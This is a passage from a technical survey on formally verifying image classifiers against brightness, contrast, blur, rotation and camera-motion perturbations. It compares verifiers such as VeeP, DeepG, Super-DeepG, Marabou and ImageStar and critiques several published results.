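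For comparison, Brückner and Lomuscio reimplemented an older method that lets each pixel vary between the lowest and highest values in its neighbourhood. In the four-pixel row, it would let the first two pixels each range over $[0.2, 0.8]$. The resulting box contains an image with those two pixels swapped, which no single kernel can produce. The older method proved robustness for none of the problems, even with 3 by 3 kernels. Its set is meant to cover every possible blur of a given size, so a proof would give a stronger guarantee, but most images in the set aren't blurs.

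### Why one parameter can still need many proofs

Mohapatra and colleagues extended their system, Semantify-NN, to colour. As hue moves around the colour wheel, for example, the red channel stays at full strength, falls to zero, stays there and rises again. The red value is therefore a piecewise linear function of hue, which a few ReLU units can compute exactly. The largest ranges that Semantify-NN certified were about 100 to 1,000 times as large as those certified by converting the same changes to a norm ball. Splitting each range into smaller parts increased the largest certified ranges by a further 100 to 300%.

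Testing separate values can miss failures even when $r = 1$, as one of the DeepCert experiments shows. Paterson and colleagues used binary search to look for the lowest haze level that changed the label of a CIFAR-10 truck, and the search returned 0.365. A formal verifier found a failure at 0.0723. The network labelled the truck an automobile at that level and at 0.15, but labelled it correctly at 0.18. Binary search is reliable only if the label stays wrong once it has changed. To return 0.365, the search must have found the correct label at 0.25 and then tested only higher levels. A sweep in steps of 0.002, the resolution of DeepCert's traffic-sign tests, would have found this failure, although it could miss a narrower one.

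A formal proof over a wide range can still fail because of relaxation error. Splitting the range helps, but very small parts waste time and large ones fail. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen choose the size of each part by learning from earlier attempts. Their system, VeeP, works as follows for a single parameter:

1. It runs a fast verifier on a few very small intervals and records the time taken and the lower bound on the margin.
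2. It fits one curve that predicts how the bound falls as the interval grows, and another that predicts the length certified per second.
3. It picks the interval with the highest predicted speed among those whose predicted bound is positive.
4. It runs the verifier on that interval, moves forward if the proof succeeds, and updates both curves.

For one ImageNet photograph, the first two predicted intervals for brightness were 0.0028 and 0.0025 wide. At that rate, covering shifts of up to 0.2 would take about 80 proofs, each spanning less than one grey level in an ordinary image file (0.0039). If the photograph and the shift are both in whole grey levels, only 52 versions of the photograph exist within that range, and running the network on all of them would take much less computation. The continuous proof is more useful when software rescales the image after the change, or when other parameters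 also vary.

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen used a grid search to find the nearest failure, then measured how much of the range up to that point VeeP could certify. On their smaller networks, VeeP certified an average of 96% of the range in 29 minutes. Splitting the range into equal intervals certified 73% in 62 minutes, and repeatedly halving any interval that failed certified 74% in 54 minutes. The gap was widest on AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier with about 600,000 units, where VeeP certified 92% of the brightness range and halving certified only 6%. The AlexNet comparison used ten images, with eight graphics processors and a three-hour limit per image.

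Verification was slower when contrast was added as a second parameter. On one digit network, VeeP certified the whole brightness range in 1.9 minutes on average, but took 54.5 minutes to certify 94% of the range for brightness and contrast together.

### The Airbus runway classifier

Elboher and colleagues compared brightness and contrast changes with independent pixel noise on a classifier that identifies objects seen from a taxiing aircraft. It takes greyscale images of 32 by 32 pixels and labels each one as aircraft, vehicle, person or no object. The network has about 8,000 ReLU units and classified 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly. Airbus doesn't intend to use this version in its products.

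The study used Marabou, the verifier that DeepCert also used, to check each correctly classified image over a grid of brightness and noise sizes. To save time, it inferred 59% of the answers by set inclusion instead of running the verifier. The search starts with the largest noise and the smallest brightness change. It lowers the noise after a counterexample and raises the brightness change after a proof, so it follows the boundary between the two outcomes instead of visiting every cell.

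The table covers the 1,097 images for which the analysis finished within 80 hours. Noise means any perturbation within an L-infinity ball, and sizes are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Brightness change | Noise | Proved robust | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | none | 1,073 | 24 | 0 |
| 0.5 | none | 958 | 139 | 0 |
| none | 0.05 | 235 | 325 | 537 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 194 | 371 | 532 |
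| none | 0.1 | 14 | 829 | 254 |

At a perturbation size of 0.1, the classifier was robust to brightness changes on 98% of the images and provably robust to noise on about 1%. Even if all 254 undecided cases turned out to be robust, the share for noise would reach only 24%.

Contrast changes caused few failures as well. With $c$ between 0.9 and 1.1, Marabou proved 1,103 of the 1,145 images robust, and with $c$ between 0.5 and 1.5 it proved 839. These sizes aren't directly comparable with those of the other perturbations, because a contrast change of 0.1 moves even a white pixel by only 0.074, and pixels near the reference value of $\mu = 0.2585$ barely change.

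Part of this result follows from set inclusion. Like haze, a brightness shift of up to $b$ stays inside the L-infinity ball of radius $b$, so it can't defeat the network on more images than noise of the same size. The experiment also shows how large the difference is, since the network withstood brightness shifts ten times as large as the independent pixel changes that defeated it on at least 30% of the images.

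Elboher and colleagues relate the noise result to sensor noise, but an L-infinity ball is a poor model of sensor noise. A counterexample in the ball can set 1,024 pixels to exactly the values that mislead the network, which random electronic noise will almost never do. The result therefore gives little evidence of how the classifier would perform with a noisy camera.

The brightness formula in the study also doesn't clip pixel values. The largest negative offset, $-0.5$, would take a pixel at the reference value of 0.2585 to about $-0.24$. The proofs for large brightness changes therefore cover many inputs that no camera can produce, but not the saturated images that a camera would produce instead. This matters much less for offsets of size 0.1.

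### A conflicting result on medical images

DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam appear to reach the opposite conclusion in their unreviewed report, *Verification of Medical Image Classifiers under Clinically Aligned Perturbations*. They trained small networks on chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions, all reduced to 28 by 28 pixels, and checked 20 images in each setting with both Marabou and α,β-CROWN. They concluded that brightness shifts expose more severe failures than independent noise and are harder to verify. For example, brightness shifts produced 23 counterexamples on a convolutional network for chest X-rays, while noise produced one.

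However, the X-ray tests used brightness shifts of 5 and 10 grey levels but noise radii of only 1 and 3. A ball of radius 3 doesn't contain a shift of 5, so the 23 failures don't conflict with the Airbus study. They show only that large shifts caused more failures than small independent changes did.

The skin-lesion experiments include one equal pair, at 5 grey levels. Each row of the table combines the 40 runs from 20 images and two verifiers.

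| Network | Set | Robust | Counterexample | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Noise, 5 | 34 | 6 | 0 |
| Fully connected | Brightness, 5 | 33 | 7 | 0 |
| Convolutional | Noise, 5 | 4 | 14 | 22 |
| Convolutional | Brightness, 5 | 8 | 21 | 11 |

The results for the fully connected network can't all be right if both tests used the same images. Every brightness counterexample of size 5 is also a noise counterexample of size 5, so the noise test can't have fewer failures than the brightness test when no run is unknown. If both verifiers decided every image and always agreed, as DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam state, each failure would count twice and the total would be even, not seven. The overall totals also differ between the text, which gives 416 robust results, 145 counterexamples and 79 unknowns, and the table comparing the two verifiers, which implies 406, 160 and 74.

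For the convolutional network, brightness could yield more counterexamples than noise because so many noise runs ended without an answer. If the images were the same, the noise balls contained at least as many failures as the brightness sets, but the verifiers didn't find them all. The verifiers also produced twice as many proofs for brightness, as one would expect from the smaller set.

The claim that brightness was harder to verify is also puzzling, since a single shared parameter normally makes a proof easier. DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam don't explain how their specifications tied the pixels together, and they remark that most verification pipelines assume independent bounds. If their files also assumed independent bounds, the brightness tests were noise tests with larger radii, which would account for the extra unknowns. Confirming this would require inspecting the files.

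A fair test of whether brightness shifts common to all pixels are easier to verify than independent pixel changes should use the same images, network, verifier, time limit and maximum change per pixel for both. It should report unknown results separately and count every brightness counterexample as a failure for the ball of independent changes too, since the ball contains it. If the brightness set still has more failures than the ball, that points to an error.

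A hospital may instead want to know whether brightness changes or sensor noise are more likely to cause a misdiagnosis, and testing both at equal sizes would be misleading for that. Scanner settings might shift every pixel by 10 grey levels while noise moves each one by only 2, so both ranges should come from measurements of the equipment. Brightness could well cause more failures in such a test because its range is larger at that hospital. This wouldn't show that brightness changes are harder to withstand than noise of the same size.

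## Rotation and camera motion

Brightness, contrast and blur compute each new pixel from fixed positions in the original image. Rotating the image or moving the camera changes those positions. A single angle can determine every pixel's value, so the perturbation dimension $r$ is still 1. But each value follows its own nonlinear curve as the angle grows, which a linear layer can't reproduce exactly.

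### Where a rotated pixel gets its value

Software usually rotates an image by working backwards. For each pixel of the new image, it finds the source point in the original that the rotation carries there. This gives every new pixel exactly one value, with no gaps or overlaps. With coordinates measured from the centre of rotation, the inverse map for an angle $\theta$ sends the new pixel $(u,v)$ to

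$$(u_0, v_0) = (u\cos\theta - v\sin\theta,\ \ u\sin\theta + v\cos\theta).$$

The source point usually falls between pixels, so the software averages the four pixels around it, giving nearer ones more weight. This is bilinear interpolation. If the point lies a fraction $a$ of the way from the left column to the right one, and $b$ of the way from the lower row to the upper one, the new value is

$$G = (1-a)(1-b)\,p_{00} + a(1-b)\,p_{10} + (1-a)b\,p_{01} + ab\,p_{11}.$$

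For example, suppose an image is black except for a white horizontal line in row 1, and consider the new pixel at $(10, 0)$.

| Angle | Source point | Value of the new pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | (10.00, 0.00) | 0.00 |
| 2° | (9.99, 0.35) | 0.35 |
| 4° | (9.98, 0.70) | 0.70 |
| 5.74° | (9.95, 1.00) | 1.00 |
| 8° | (9.90, 1.39) | 0.61 |
| 11.54° | (9.80, 2.00) | 0.00 |

The pixel goes from black to white and back, with a sharp peak where the source point crosses row 1. The pixel at $(1, 0)$ only reaches 0.2 over the same range, because its source point is close to the centre and hardly moves.

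Shifts by whole pixels are easier to verify than rotations because there are finitely many of them, so Mohapatra and colleagues run the network on every shifted image. They need a verifier for rotations because the angle varies continuously.

### The average of two rotated images

The average of two rotated images is usually a double exposure, such as the two half-bright crossing lines in the example above. Two copies of a handwritten 3 at different angles can even average to a picture that looks like an 8. Suppose a classifier correctly labels both copies 3 and the average 8. A verifier that relaxes each ReLU unit to straight lines over the whole range of angles obtains a lower bound on the margin of 3 over 8 that is linear in the pixels. The bound also holds at the average, because every unit's input there lies between its inputs for the two copies. Since the bound is linear, its value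 at the average is the mean of its values at the two copies. It therefore can't be positive for both copies, because it would then be positive at the average, which the classifier labels 8. So the verifier can't use this bound to prove that both copies are labeled 3.

A single pass of such a verifier therefore can't certify the range, even though the classifier is right at every angle. The verifier has to split the range so that no single proof covers both copies, since better bounds on individual pixels don't help. Two copies at nearly equal angles average to a slightly blurred 3, which doesn't cause this conflict.

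### Straight-line bounds in DeepG

An early verifier for rotation gave each pixel an interval. For the pixel at $(10,0)$, this interval is $[0,1]$ and contains no information. Balunović, Baader and colleagues, in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced a more precise method, DeepG, in 2019. It bounds each pixel by two straight lines:

$$a\theta + b \ \le\ G(\theta)\ \le\ a'\theta + b'.$$

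These bounds preserve part of the dependence between pixels because the same $\theta$ appears in all of them. DeepG fits its lines to the final pixel value, which avoids the error that each step would add if the sines, products and interpolation were bounded separately. It also handles scaling, shearing, translation and combinations of these, with one coefficient per parameter.

To find the lower line, DeepG samples $N$ angles and solves a linear program that makes the average gap as small as possible:

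$$\min_{a,b}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[G(\theta_i) - (a\theta_i + b)\bigr] \quad \text{with } a\theta_i + b \le G(\theta_i) \text{ for every } i.$$

Balunović and colleagues track one pixel of a digit as the rotation angle $\theta$ goes from 0 to $\pi/4$ radians. At the sampled angles 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, the pixel's values are 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. The line fitted as a lower bound, $1.07 - 0.9\theta$, passes through the first and last samples. It isn't a valid bound over the whole range, because at $\theta = 0$ it equals 1.07, which is above the maximum pixel value of 1.

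DeepG must therefore find out how far the line can rise above the curve. It defines the violation $f(\theta) = a\theta + b - G(\theta)$ and computes a Lipschitz constant $L$, a number that the slope of $f$ never exceeds in size. On a part of the range with midpoint $m$ and width $h$,

$$f(\theta) \le f(m) + \frac{Lh}{2}.$$

One evaluation thus limits the violation throughout the part. DeepG keeps splitting the part with the highest limit until no part's limit exceeds the largest violation found so far by more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$. In the example, the largest violation found is 0.08 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.02. Lowering the line by their sum gives $0.97 - 0.9\theta$, which is a sound lower bound at every angle in the range.

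The tolerance makes the set slightly larger than necessary. Even a pixel that the rotation never changes gets bounds $\varepsilon$ below and above its true value, and can vary within them independently of the other pixels. A proof must therefore show that the network is robust to a little independent noise as well as to the rotation.

### Bounds with a bend

A single line is a poor upper bound for the pixel at $(10,0)$. It has to pass over the peak in the middle of the range, so its average height can't be much below 1. Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, use several lines for each bound:

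$$\max_{j}\,(a_j\theta + b_j)\ \le\ G(\theta)\ \le\ \min_{j}\,(a'_j\theta + b'_j).$$

With two lines, the upper bound can rise to the peak and fall again, which halves the enclosed area in this example. The region is still convex, so it contains the average of any two rotated images, and the problem with the digit 3 remains.

Fitting all the lines of a bound together is hard because the best place for the bend depends on the lines. Batten and colleagues first fit a single line, use its error to choose where to divide the range, and then fit one line to each side. They choose each line to minimise its gap from the function on its own side, while keeping it a valid bound at the samples on both sides. A Lipschitz search like DeepG's then finds how far to shift the bound to make it sound.

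One experiment compared straight and bent bounds on 50 digit images, using the complete verifier Venus and one set of bounds for the whole range. On a convolutional network, bent bounds raised the share of images certified from 20% to 48% for rotations of up to 10 degrees, and from 0% to 32% for small translations. Verification was also faster on average, because the tighter input set saved more time than the extra constraints added.

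The results for a small two-layer network show that the verifier's counterexamples need checking. With straight bounds and rotations of up to 5 degrees, Venus certified 26% of the images and returned counterexamples for the other 74%. With bent bounds it certified 28%, so at least one image that had a counterexample under straight bounds was proved robust under bent ones. If the proof is right, that counterexample was spurious, like those that come from an enclosing box.

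Batten and colleagues also compared their results with DeepG's published ones. On digits rotated by up to 30 degrees, DeepG certified 87.8%, straight bounds with Venus 90.8%, and bent bounds 92.9%. On CIFAR-10 images with rotation and shearing together ($r = 2$), the figures were 54.2%, 65.0% and 66.0%. So most of the improvement on CIFAR-10 came from the stronger verifier and the limits on pixel values that Batten and colleagues added to the straight bounds. The bend matters less in these tests because they split each range into parts, and a short piece of a curve is nearly straight.

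### Using shorter ranges

If short pieces are nearly straight, a verifier could keep using simple lines and split the range more finely. Finer splitting was impractical with DeepG, which solves a separate linear program for every pixel. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) presents Super-DeepG, a faster version that runs on a graphics processor.

The best lower line always touches at least one sample, since otherwise one could raise it. Super-DeepG therefore takes each sample in turn as the point of contact, computes the best slope from a formula, and keeps the best line overall. For the Lipschitz step, it replaces repeated splitting with an even grid. Over a range of width $W$, a grid of at least $LW/(2\varepsilon)$ cells guarantees the tolerance $\varepsilon$. Super-DeepG can carry out both steps for all pixels at once.

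The table compares the methods on 100 digit images rotated by up to 30 degrees in either direction. The network classified 98 of the unrotated images correctly.

| Method | Width of each part | Images certified | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepG | 6° | 86 | 48.4 |
| Batten and colleagues, bent bounds | 6° | 91 | 28.3 |
| Super-DeepG | 6° | 86 | 1.1 |
| DeepG | 1° | 98 | 210.7 |
| Super-DeepG | 1° | 98 | 0.4 |

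Bent bounds certified five more images than straight ones when the range was split into 6-degree parts, but with 1-degree parts, straight bounds certified every image that the network had classified correctly. For a single angle, splitting the range therefore handles the curvature with less computation than bending the bounds. The times overstate the benefit of the new formulas, because DeepG ran on an older 20-core processor and the figures for bent bounds come from the earlier publication.

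Splitting works less well with interval bounds. For rotations of up to 10 degrees, Super-DeepG certified 65% of CIFAR-10 images using 1-degree parts. A fast interval-based tool certified only 23%, even with parts two millionths of a degree wide. A part that narrow is practically a single image, so something other than loose intervals, such as rounding error, may have contributed.

Super-DeepG was also tested on a network for TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The network had no special training for rotation. Super-DeepG proved it robust to rotations of up to 5 degrees in either direction on 18 of 100 images, taking about four seconds per image.

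### From rotated images to moving cameras

A camera that turns sideways doesn't simply rotate the picture. One side of a road sign becomes larger than the other, and parallel edges start to converge. Durand and colleagues extended the bent bounds to such changes using homographies, which are the maps between two views of a flat surface. For a camera that turns by $R$ and moves by $t$, the homography is

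$$H = K\left(R - \tfrac{1}{d}\,t\,n^\top\right)K^{-1},$$

where $K$ contains the focal length and the centre of the image, $n$ is the direction perpendicular to the surface, and $d$ gives the surface's distance. To find the source point of a new pixel $(u,v)$, one computes $h = H^{-1}(u,v,1)^\top$ and divides:

$$(u_0, v_0) = \left(\frac{h_1}{h_3},\ \frac{h_2}{h_3}\right).$$

The denominator $h_3$ produces the perspective effect, but the source point's speed grows without bound as $h_3$ approaches zero. Its path has no finite Lipschitz constant there, and computing the shift that makes a fitted bound sound requires one.

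The case of yaw, where the camera turns left or right, shows when this happens. Let $f$ be the focal length in pixels, $x_c$ the horizontal centre of the image, and $\alpha$ the angle between the camera's axis and the ray through the new pixel, so that $u - x_c = f\tan\alpha$. The formula of Durand and colleagues for a yaw of $\psi$ then simplifies to

$$u_0 - x_c = f\tan(\alpha + \psi).$$

In an image 32 pixels wide with $f = 50$, a pixel 10 columns right of the centre has $\alpha = 11.3°$. After a yaw of 5 degrees, its source point is $50\tan 16.3° \approx 14.6$ columns from the centre. The formula fails when $\alpha + \psi$ reaches 90 degrees, because the ray is then parallel to the original image plane and never meets it. For this pixel, the critical yaw is 78.7 degrees. Durand and colleagues found critical angles between 72 and 90 degrees in their experiments, far outside the ranges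 they verified.

Within a range that excludes the critical angle, the source point moves fastest at one of the two ends, so the verifier can limit its speed by checking both. It also needs the steepest change in brightness between neighbouring pixels. For a lower bound whose steepest line has slope $w$, a valid Lipschitz constant is

$$L = |w| + \sup\left|\frac{\partial I}{\partial u}\right|\,\sup\left|\frac{\partial u_0}{\partial \psi}\right| + \sup\left|\frac{\partial I}{\partial v}\right|\,\sup\left|\frac{\partial v_0}{\partial \psi}\right|,$$

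where $I$ is the interpolated original image. The first term is necessary because the violation depends on the slope of the fitted line as well as on the pixel. Without it, $L$ could be too small and the shifted bound unsound. In an erratum dated 23 April 2026, Durand and colleagues report adding this term, which had been missing from the code, and correcting the interpolation. They don't say whether the corrections changed any published results.

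### Tests on competition networks

Durand and colleagues first compared their program with a reimplementation of the earlier method, using ordinary image rotations because the earlier method can't handle perspective. For 5-degree rotations of CIFAR-10 images, the new program took 99 seconds per image instead of 910, which is the 89% reduction given in their summary. The reduction on digits was slightly larger, at 92%. For 20-degree rotations of CIFAR-10 images, the reduction fell to 40%, but the new bounds enclosed 7% less area than the earlier method's, compared with only about 1% less at 5 degrees.

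They then tested networks from the verification competition on 100 images per dataset, varying one camera parameter at a time. The table gives the percentage certified for one network per dataset.

| Camera motion | Range | Effect on the image | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll | 0 to 5° | rotation | 61 | 69 | 0 |
| Pitch | 0 to 5° | perspective | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Yaw | 0 to 5° | perspective | 25 | 7 | 0 |
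| Along the line of sight | 0 to 1 m | perspective | 50 | 21 | 0 |
| Sideways | 0 to 1 m | shear | 73 | 83 | 0 |
| Vertical | 0 to 1 m | vertical stretch | 53 | 24 | 0 |

Only three of the six motions involve perspective. Durand and colleagues say that roll and sideways motion score high because they are affine, meaning that parallel lines stay parallel. But the vertical stretch is also affine, and the CIFAR-10 network was certified for only 24% of images under it. The size of the change at each pixel probably matters too, and 1 metre of motion doesn't necessarily change the image as much as 5 degrees of rotation does.

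These percentages are lower limits on the networks' robustness, because a missing certificate can come from a real failure, a timeout or an image that only the relaxed set contains. On MNIST, the share certified against yaw fell from 76% at 1 degree to 25% at 5 degrees and 0 at 10 degrees. Durand and colleagues mention splitting the range as the usual remedy, but these figures appear to come from one set of bounds over the whole range. Splitting helped Super-DeepG so much that it might well recover some of the missing certificates here.

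The tolerance may explain part of the result for traffic signs. In these tests $\varepsilon$ was 0.01, or about 2.5 grey levels, so each proof also had to cover independent changes of roughly that size in nearly every pixel. Durand and colleagues note that the traffic-sign networks are known to be fragile within L-p balls. Such a network could fail this test with hardly any camera motion. Running the verifier with the motion range set to zero would show how many certificates are lost to the tolerance alone.

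### The runway classifier

Durand and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict whether a runway is visible from an approaching aircraft, which could help a pilot decide whether to continue the landing. They reduced the images to 32 by 32 pixels so that the verifier could handle them. The network classified 594 of 656 test images correctly. Its training data included randomly rotated and distorted images, but they used no training method designed to make it provably robust.

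The verifier certified 16% of the tested images for camera translations of 10 centimetres and 1% for rotations of 1 degree. The 16% is remarkably low for such a small movement. In the formula for sideways motion, a source point moves by at most $\Delta y\,|v - y_c|/z$ pixels, where $\Delta y$ is the distance moved, $y_c$ the vertical centre of the image and $z$ the camera's height. At a height of 100 metres, a 10-centimetre move gives at most $0.1 \times 16/100 = 0.016$ pixels, so no intensity can change by more than 0.016, which is hardly more than the tolerance of 0.01.

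If the runway test used that tolerance and similar heights, the result may reflect the classifier's sensitivity to faint pixel noise more than the effect of camera motion. Durand and colleagues present it as a practical vulnerability, but confirming that would require rendering the runway from the slightly moved camera and finding images whose label actually changes.

### Flat scenes and missing borders

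The camera model assumes that lens distortion is known and that the subject is flat and unobstructed. The second assumption matters a great deal for translations, because when a camera moves past a real street, near objects shift more than distant ones (parallax) and may hide what is behind them. No homography can reproduce either effect. A runway or a road marking fits the assumption well. If the camera only turns about its own optical centre, there is no parallax, so the formula holds for scenes of any shape. However, a camera mounted on a car or an aircraft usually moves as well as turns.

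The translation formulas in these tests also treat the picture as level ground seen by a level camera, which is why sideways motion shears it. An upright traffic sign facing the camera would shift across the image instead, so the results for translated traffic signs don't describe a car changing lanes in front of a sign. A digit or a CIFAR-10 photograph has no ground plane on which to measure distances in metres.

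Separate certificates for pitch and roll don't cover an aircraft that does both at once, and the reported tests include no such combination.

A turning camera also brings into view parts of the scene that the original photograph doesn't contain. In the 32-pixel example, a yaw of 5 degrees leaves almost five columns at one edge, or about 15% of the image, without a source point. The software has to fill them, a step called padding. Durand and colleagues used black in their main tests. For yaw of up to 2.5 degrees on CIFAR-10, they certified 34% of images with black padding and 42% when they mirrored the image at its edge. At 5 degrees the figures were 7% and 9%. For traffic signs, mirroring made no difference. With any padding, the certificate covers images with an invented border, but a real camera would record the actual scene there.

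## How dimension affects deterministic verifiers

Durand and colleagues could certify only 7% of CIFAR-10 images against a camera turning left or right (yaw) by up to 5 degrees, a perturbation with one free parameter. On a digit classifier, GPUPoly proved robustness for 94% of random boxes with 34 free pixels. The networks differ, but the contrast is large enough to show that the perturbation dimension $r$ alone doesn't determine how hard a proof will be.

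### Five quantities behind the cost

| Quantity | Main effect on a proof |
|---|---|
| Number of pixels | Size of the input and of the first layers |
| Perturbation dimension $r$ | Number of cells when a verifier splits the parameters, and number of variables it has to track |
| Width of each parameter's range | How many units become unstable, and how loose their bounds are |
| Number of unstable units | Number of cases in an exact search, and total relaxation error |
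| Network size | Time and memory for each pass through the network |

The user's choice of perturbation set and network determines the number of unstable units. That number usually matters most for an exact proof.

The other quantities can vary separately from $r$. For example, if each selected pixel has its own coefficient in the darkening formula of Pal and colleagues, instead of sharing one, $r$ rises from 1 to the number of selected pixels, while the network, the pixels affected and the width of every range stay the same.

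### A shared offset and its enclosing box

A small layer shows how this change affects a proof. Adding a common offset between $-0.1$ and $0.1$ to the four-pixel row used earlier, $x = (0.2, 0.8, 0.5, 0.9)$, gives a set of dimension 1. Its enclosing box has dimension 4 because each pixel can change independently by up to 0.1. All pixels stay between 0 and 1, so clipping has no effect.

The layer has three ReLU units, A, B and C:

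| Unit and its input | Range under the shared offset | Range over the box |
|---|---|---|
| A: $x_2 - x_1 - 0.45$ | always 0.15 | $-0.05$ to 0.35 |
| B: $x_4 - x_3 - 0.3$ | always 0.10 | $-0.10$ to 0.30 |
| C: $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 - 2.3$ | $-0.30$ to 0.50 | $-0.30$ to 0.50 |

The offset cancels in A and B, so only C is unstable. On the box, all three are. Let the margin be

$$m = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_A) + \mathrm{ReLU}(z_B) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z_C) + 0.3.$$

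Under the shared offset, intervals give $m \ge 0.15 + 0.10 - 0.50 + 0.3 = 0.05$, which proves robustness. On the box, they give $m \ge 0 + 0 - 0.50 + 0.3 = -0.20$. Replacing each unit with its best straight-line bounds raises this to about $-0.04$, which still doesn't prove robustness.

The box contains no counterexample, because the true minimum of $m$ over the box is also 0.05. The proof fails only because A and B have become unstable and relaxing them adds error. A verifier can still complete the proof by splitting on C. If $z_C \le 0$, the margin is at least 0.3. If $z_C \ge 0$, then $m \ge z_A + z_B - z_C + 0.3$, which never falls below 0.05. In a real network, the extra dimensions can make thousands of units unstable instead of two, and it isn't known in advance which splits will help.

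### Enumeration and input splitting

When a perturbation set has few dimensions, the simplest way to verify a network is to run it on every member of the set. This works only if the set is finite, as it is for images with 256 grey levels under a single shadow. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei et al., 2017) is an early example of verification by enumeration.

For a continuous set, a verifier can divide each parameter's range into short intervals and prove robustness on every resulting cell. With 100 intervals per parameter, there are $100^r$ cells. The last column is calculated at an assumed 10 milliseconds per proof.

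| $r$ | Cells | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 second |
| 2 | 10,000 | 100 seconds |
| 3 | $10^6$ | 2.8 hours |
| 6 | $10^{12}$ | 317 years |

Verifiers can do better than a uniform grid by using large cells where the proof is easy. VeeP does this, but it still slowed down greatly when contrast was added to brightness as a second parameter.

With thousands of parameters, splitting the inputs hardly helps. Suppose a first-layer unit gives equal weight to 3,072 independent intensities. Halving the range of one intensity narrows the unit's range by one part in 6,144, so almost every unstable unit stays unstable. Verifiers for norm balls therefore usually split on the units instead.

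### Zonotopes, stars and ImageStars

Reachability methods push the whole perturbation set through the network one layer at a time, and end with a reachable set of possible outputs. A zonotope describes a set as

$$\Bigl\{\,c + \sum_{i=1}^{m} \alpha_i g_i \;:\; -1 \le \alpha_i \le 1\,\Bigr\},$$

where $c$ is the centre and each generator $g_i$ is a direction in which the set extends. If the image depends linearly on the parameters, the input needs one generator per parameter. Linear layers, including convolutions, transform the centre and the generators exactly and add no new ones.

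An unstable ReLU unit bends the set, so the method encloses the unit's output in a sloping band and adds a generator for the band's width. In the example, the shared offset grows from one generator to two, and the box from four to seven. The band for unit C includes outputs as low as $-0.19$, although a ReLU unit never produces a negative value.

A star set removes these impossible outputs by attaching linear constraints to the coefficients. An ImageStar does the same but keeps its centre and generators in the form of images, so that convolutions apply to them directly. Tran and colleagues illustrate this with a unit whose input $z$ lies between $-3$ and 1. They introduce a new variable $\beta$ for its output and require

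$$\beta \ge 0, \qquad \beta \ge z, \qquad \beta \le \tfrac{1}{4}(z + 3).$$

These constraints form the smallest triangle that contains the bent line. Each unstable unit adds one variable and three constraints to the star.

The tighter shape takes longer to process because finding a unit's exact range now requires linear programming, which minimises or maximises a linear function under linear constraints. Tran and colleagues estimate that if each linear program takes 0.01 seconds, finding the ranges for a layer of 224 by 224 by 32 values would take about 10 hours. Their method therefore first estimates the ranges quickly from the limits on each variable, then solves linear programs only for units that might be unstable.

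Memory use grows with the number of generators times the size of the layer. If 100 units in the first ReLU layer of VGG19, a large photograph classifier, are unstable, the next layer receives an ImageStar with 100 generators of 224 by 224 by 64 values each, which takes about 2.4 gigabytes. A perturbation set with 100 independent parameters starts with 100 generators, so it takes as much memory at that layer even if every unit is stable.

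### ImageStar timings from 2020

Tran and colleagues timed the approximate ImageStar method on their darkening sets, in which every selected pixel of a digit varies independently near black. The table gives times in seconds, apparently totals for 100 images. The setting $\delta$ controls the width of each pixel's range, and the pixel counts are averages.

| Network | $\delta$ | 15 pixels | 21 pixels | 25 pixels |
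|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.005 | 16 | 19 | 26 |
| Small | 0.015 | 53 | 86 | 119 |
| Medium | 0.005 | 52 | 69 | 103 |
| Medium | 0.015 | 749 | 1,168 | 2,462 |
| Large | 0.005 | 67 | 105 | 123 |
| Large | 0.015 | 489 | 1,053 | 1,523 |

Going from 15 to 25 pixels multiplied the verification time by 1.6 to 3.3, and tripling the width multiplied it by 3.3 to 24. These factors don't show whether pixel count or width matters more, because tripling is a larger increase than going from 15 to 25. In nearly every case, the time grew by a larger factor than the pixel count or width did. Within these narrow ranges, increasing the width mostly slowed the proofs and had almost no effect on how many images the method certified.

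Network size doesn't explain the differences in verification time. With the wider ranges, the large network took less time to verify than the medium one. It may have had fewer unstable units, but Tran and colleagues don't report how many each network had. The pixel comparison is also somewhat confounded, because a lower threshold blackens more of the digit.

The poor results for zonotopes on digits in the same experiments probably reflect Tran and colleagues' reimplementation more than zonotopes in general. Their version proved none of the networks robust and needed 93 seconds for one digit, compared with 0.74 seconds for ImageStar. They also ran the original zonotope tool, DeepZ, on a CIFAR-10 network with a brightening set. At the largest setting, DeepZ certified 44 of 48 images in 129 seconds, and ImageStar certified 46 in 468 seconds. Raising the brightening setting, which lets more pixels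 change, increased DeepZ's time by only 12% but made ImageStar six times slower, because DeepZ solves no linear programs.

### Solving fewer linear programs

Tran and colleagues found that in one proof on VGG19, the 18 ReLU layers and 5 max-pooling layers took nearly all the time, while the convolutional and fully connected layers took very little. A max-pooling layer keeps only the largest value in each small region. If two values in a region could each be the largest, the method has to split the set or add a variable, much as it does for an unstable ReLU unit.

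*Robustness Verification of Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks Using Relaxed Reachability* reduces this work by letting the user choose what percentage of the linear programs to solve. The other units keep their rougher estimated ranges, which make the reachable set larger. A proof is still valid, but the verifier is more likely to return "unknown". The method saved considerable time on networks whose ReLU layers took up most of the analysis time, including some classifiers.

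It doesn't reduce $r$, and the star still needs a generator for every parameter. Users can also make verification easier by choosing a different network. The segmentation networks that were accurate and comparatively easy to verify had few ReLU layers and used average pooling, which is linear and so never splits the set.

### Bound propagation

Bound propagation avoids storing the reachable set. It works backwards from the margin to a linear lower bound on the network's inputs. If a layer in front of the network computes the image from the parameters, the result has the form

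$$m(\theta) \ \ge\ b + \sum_{i=1}^{r} a_i\theta_i.$$

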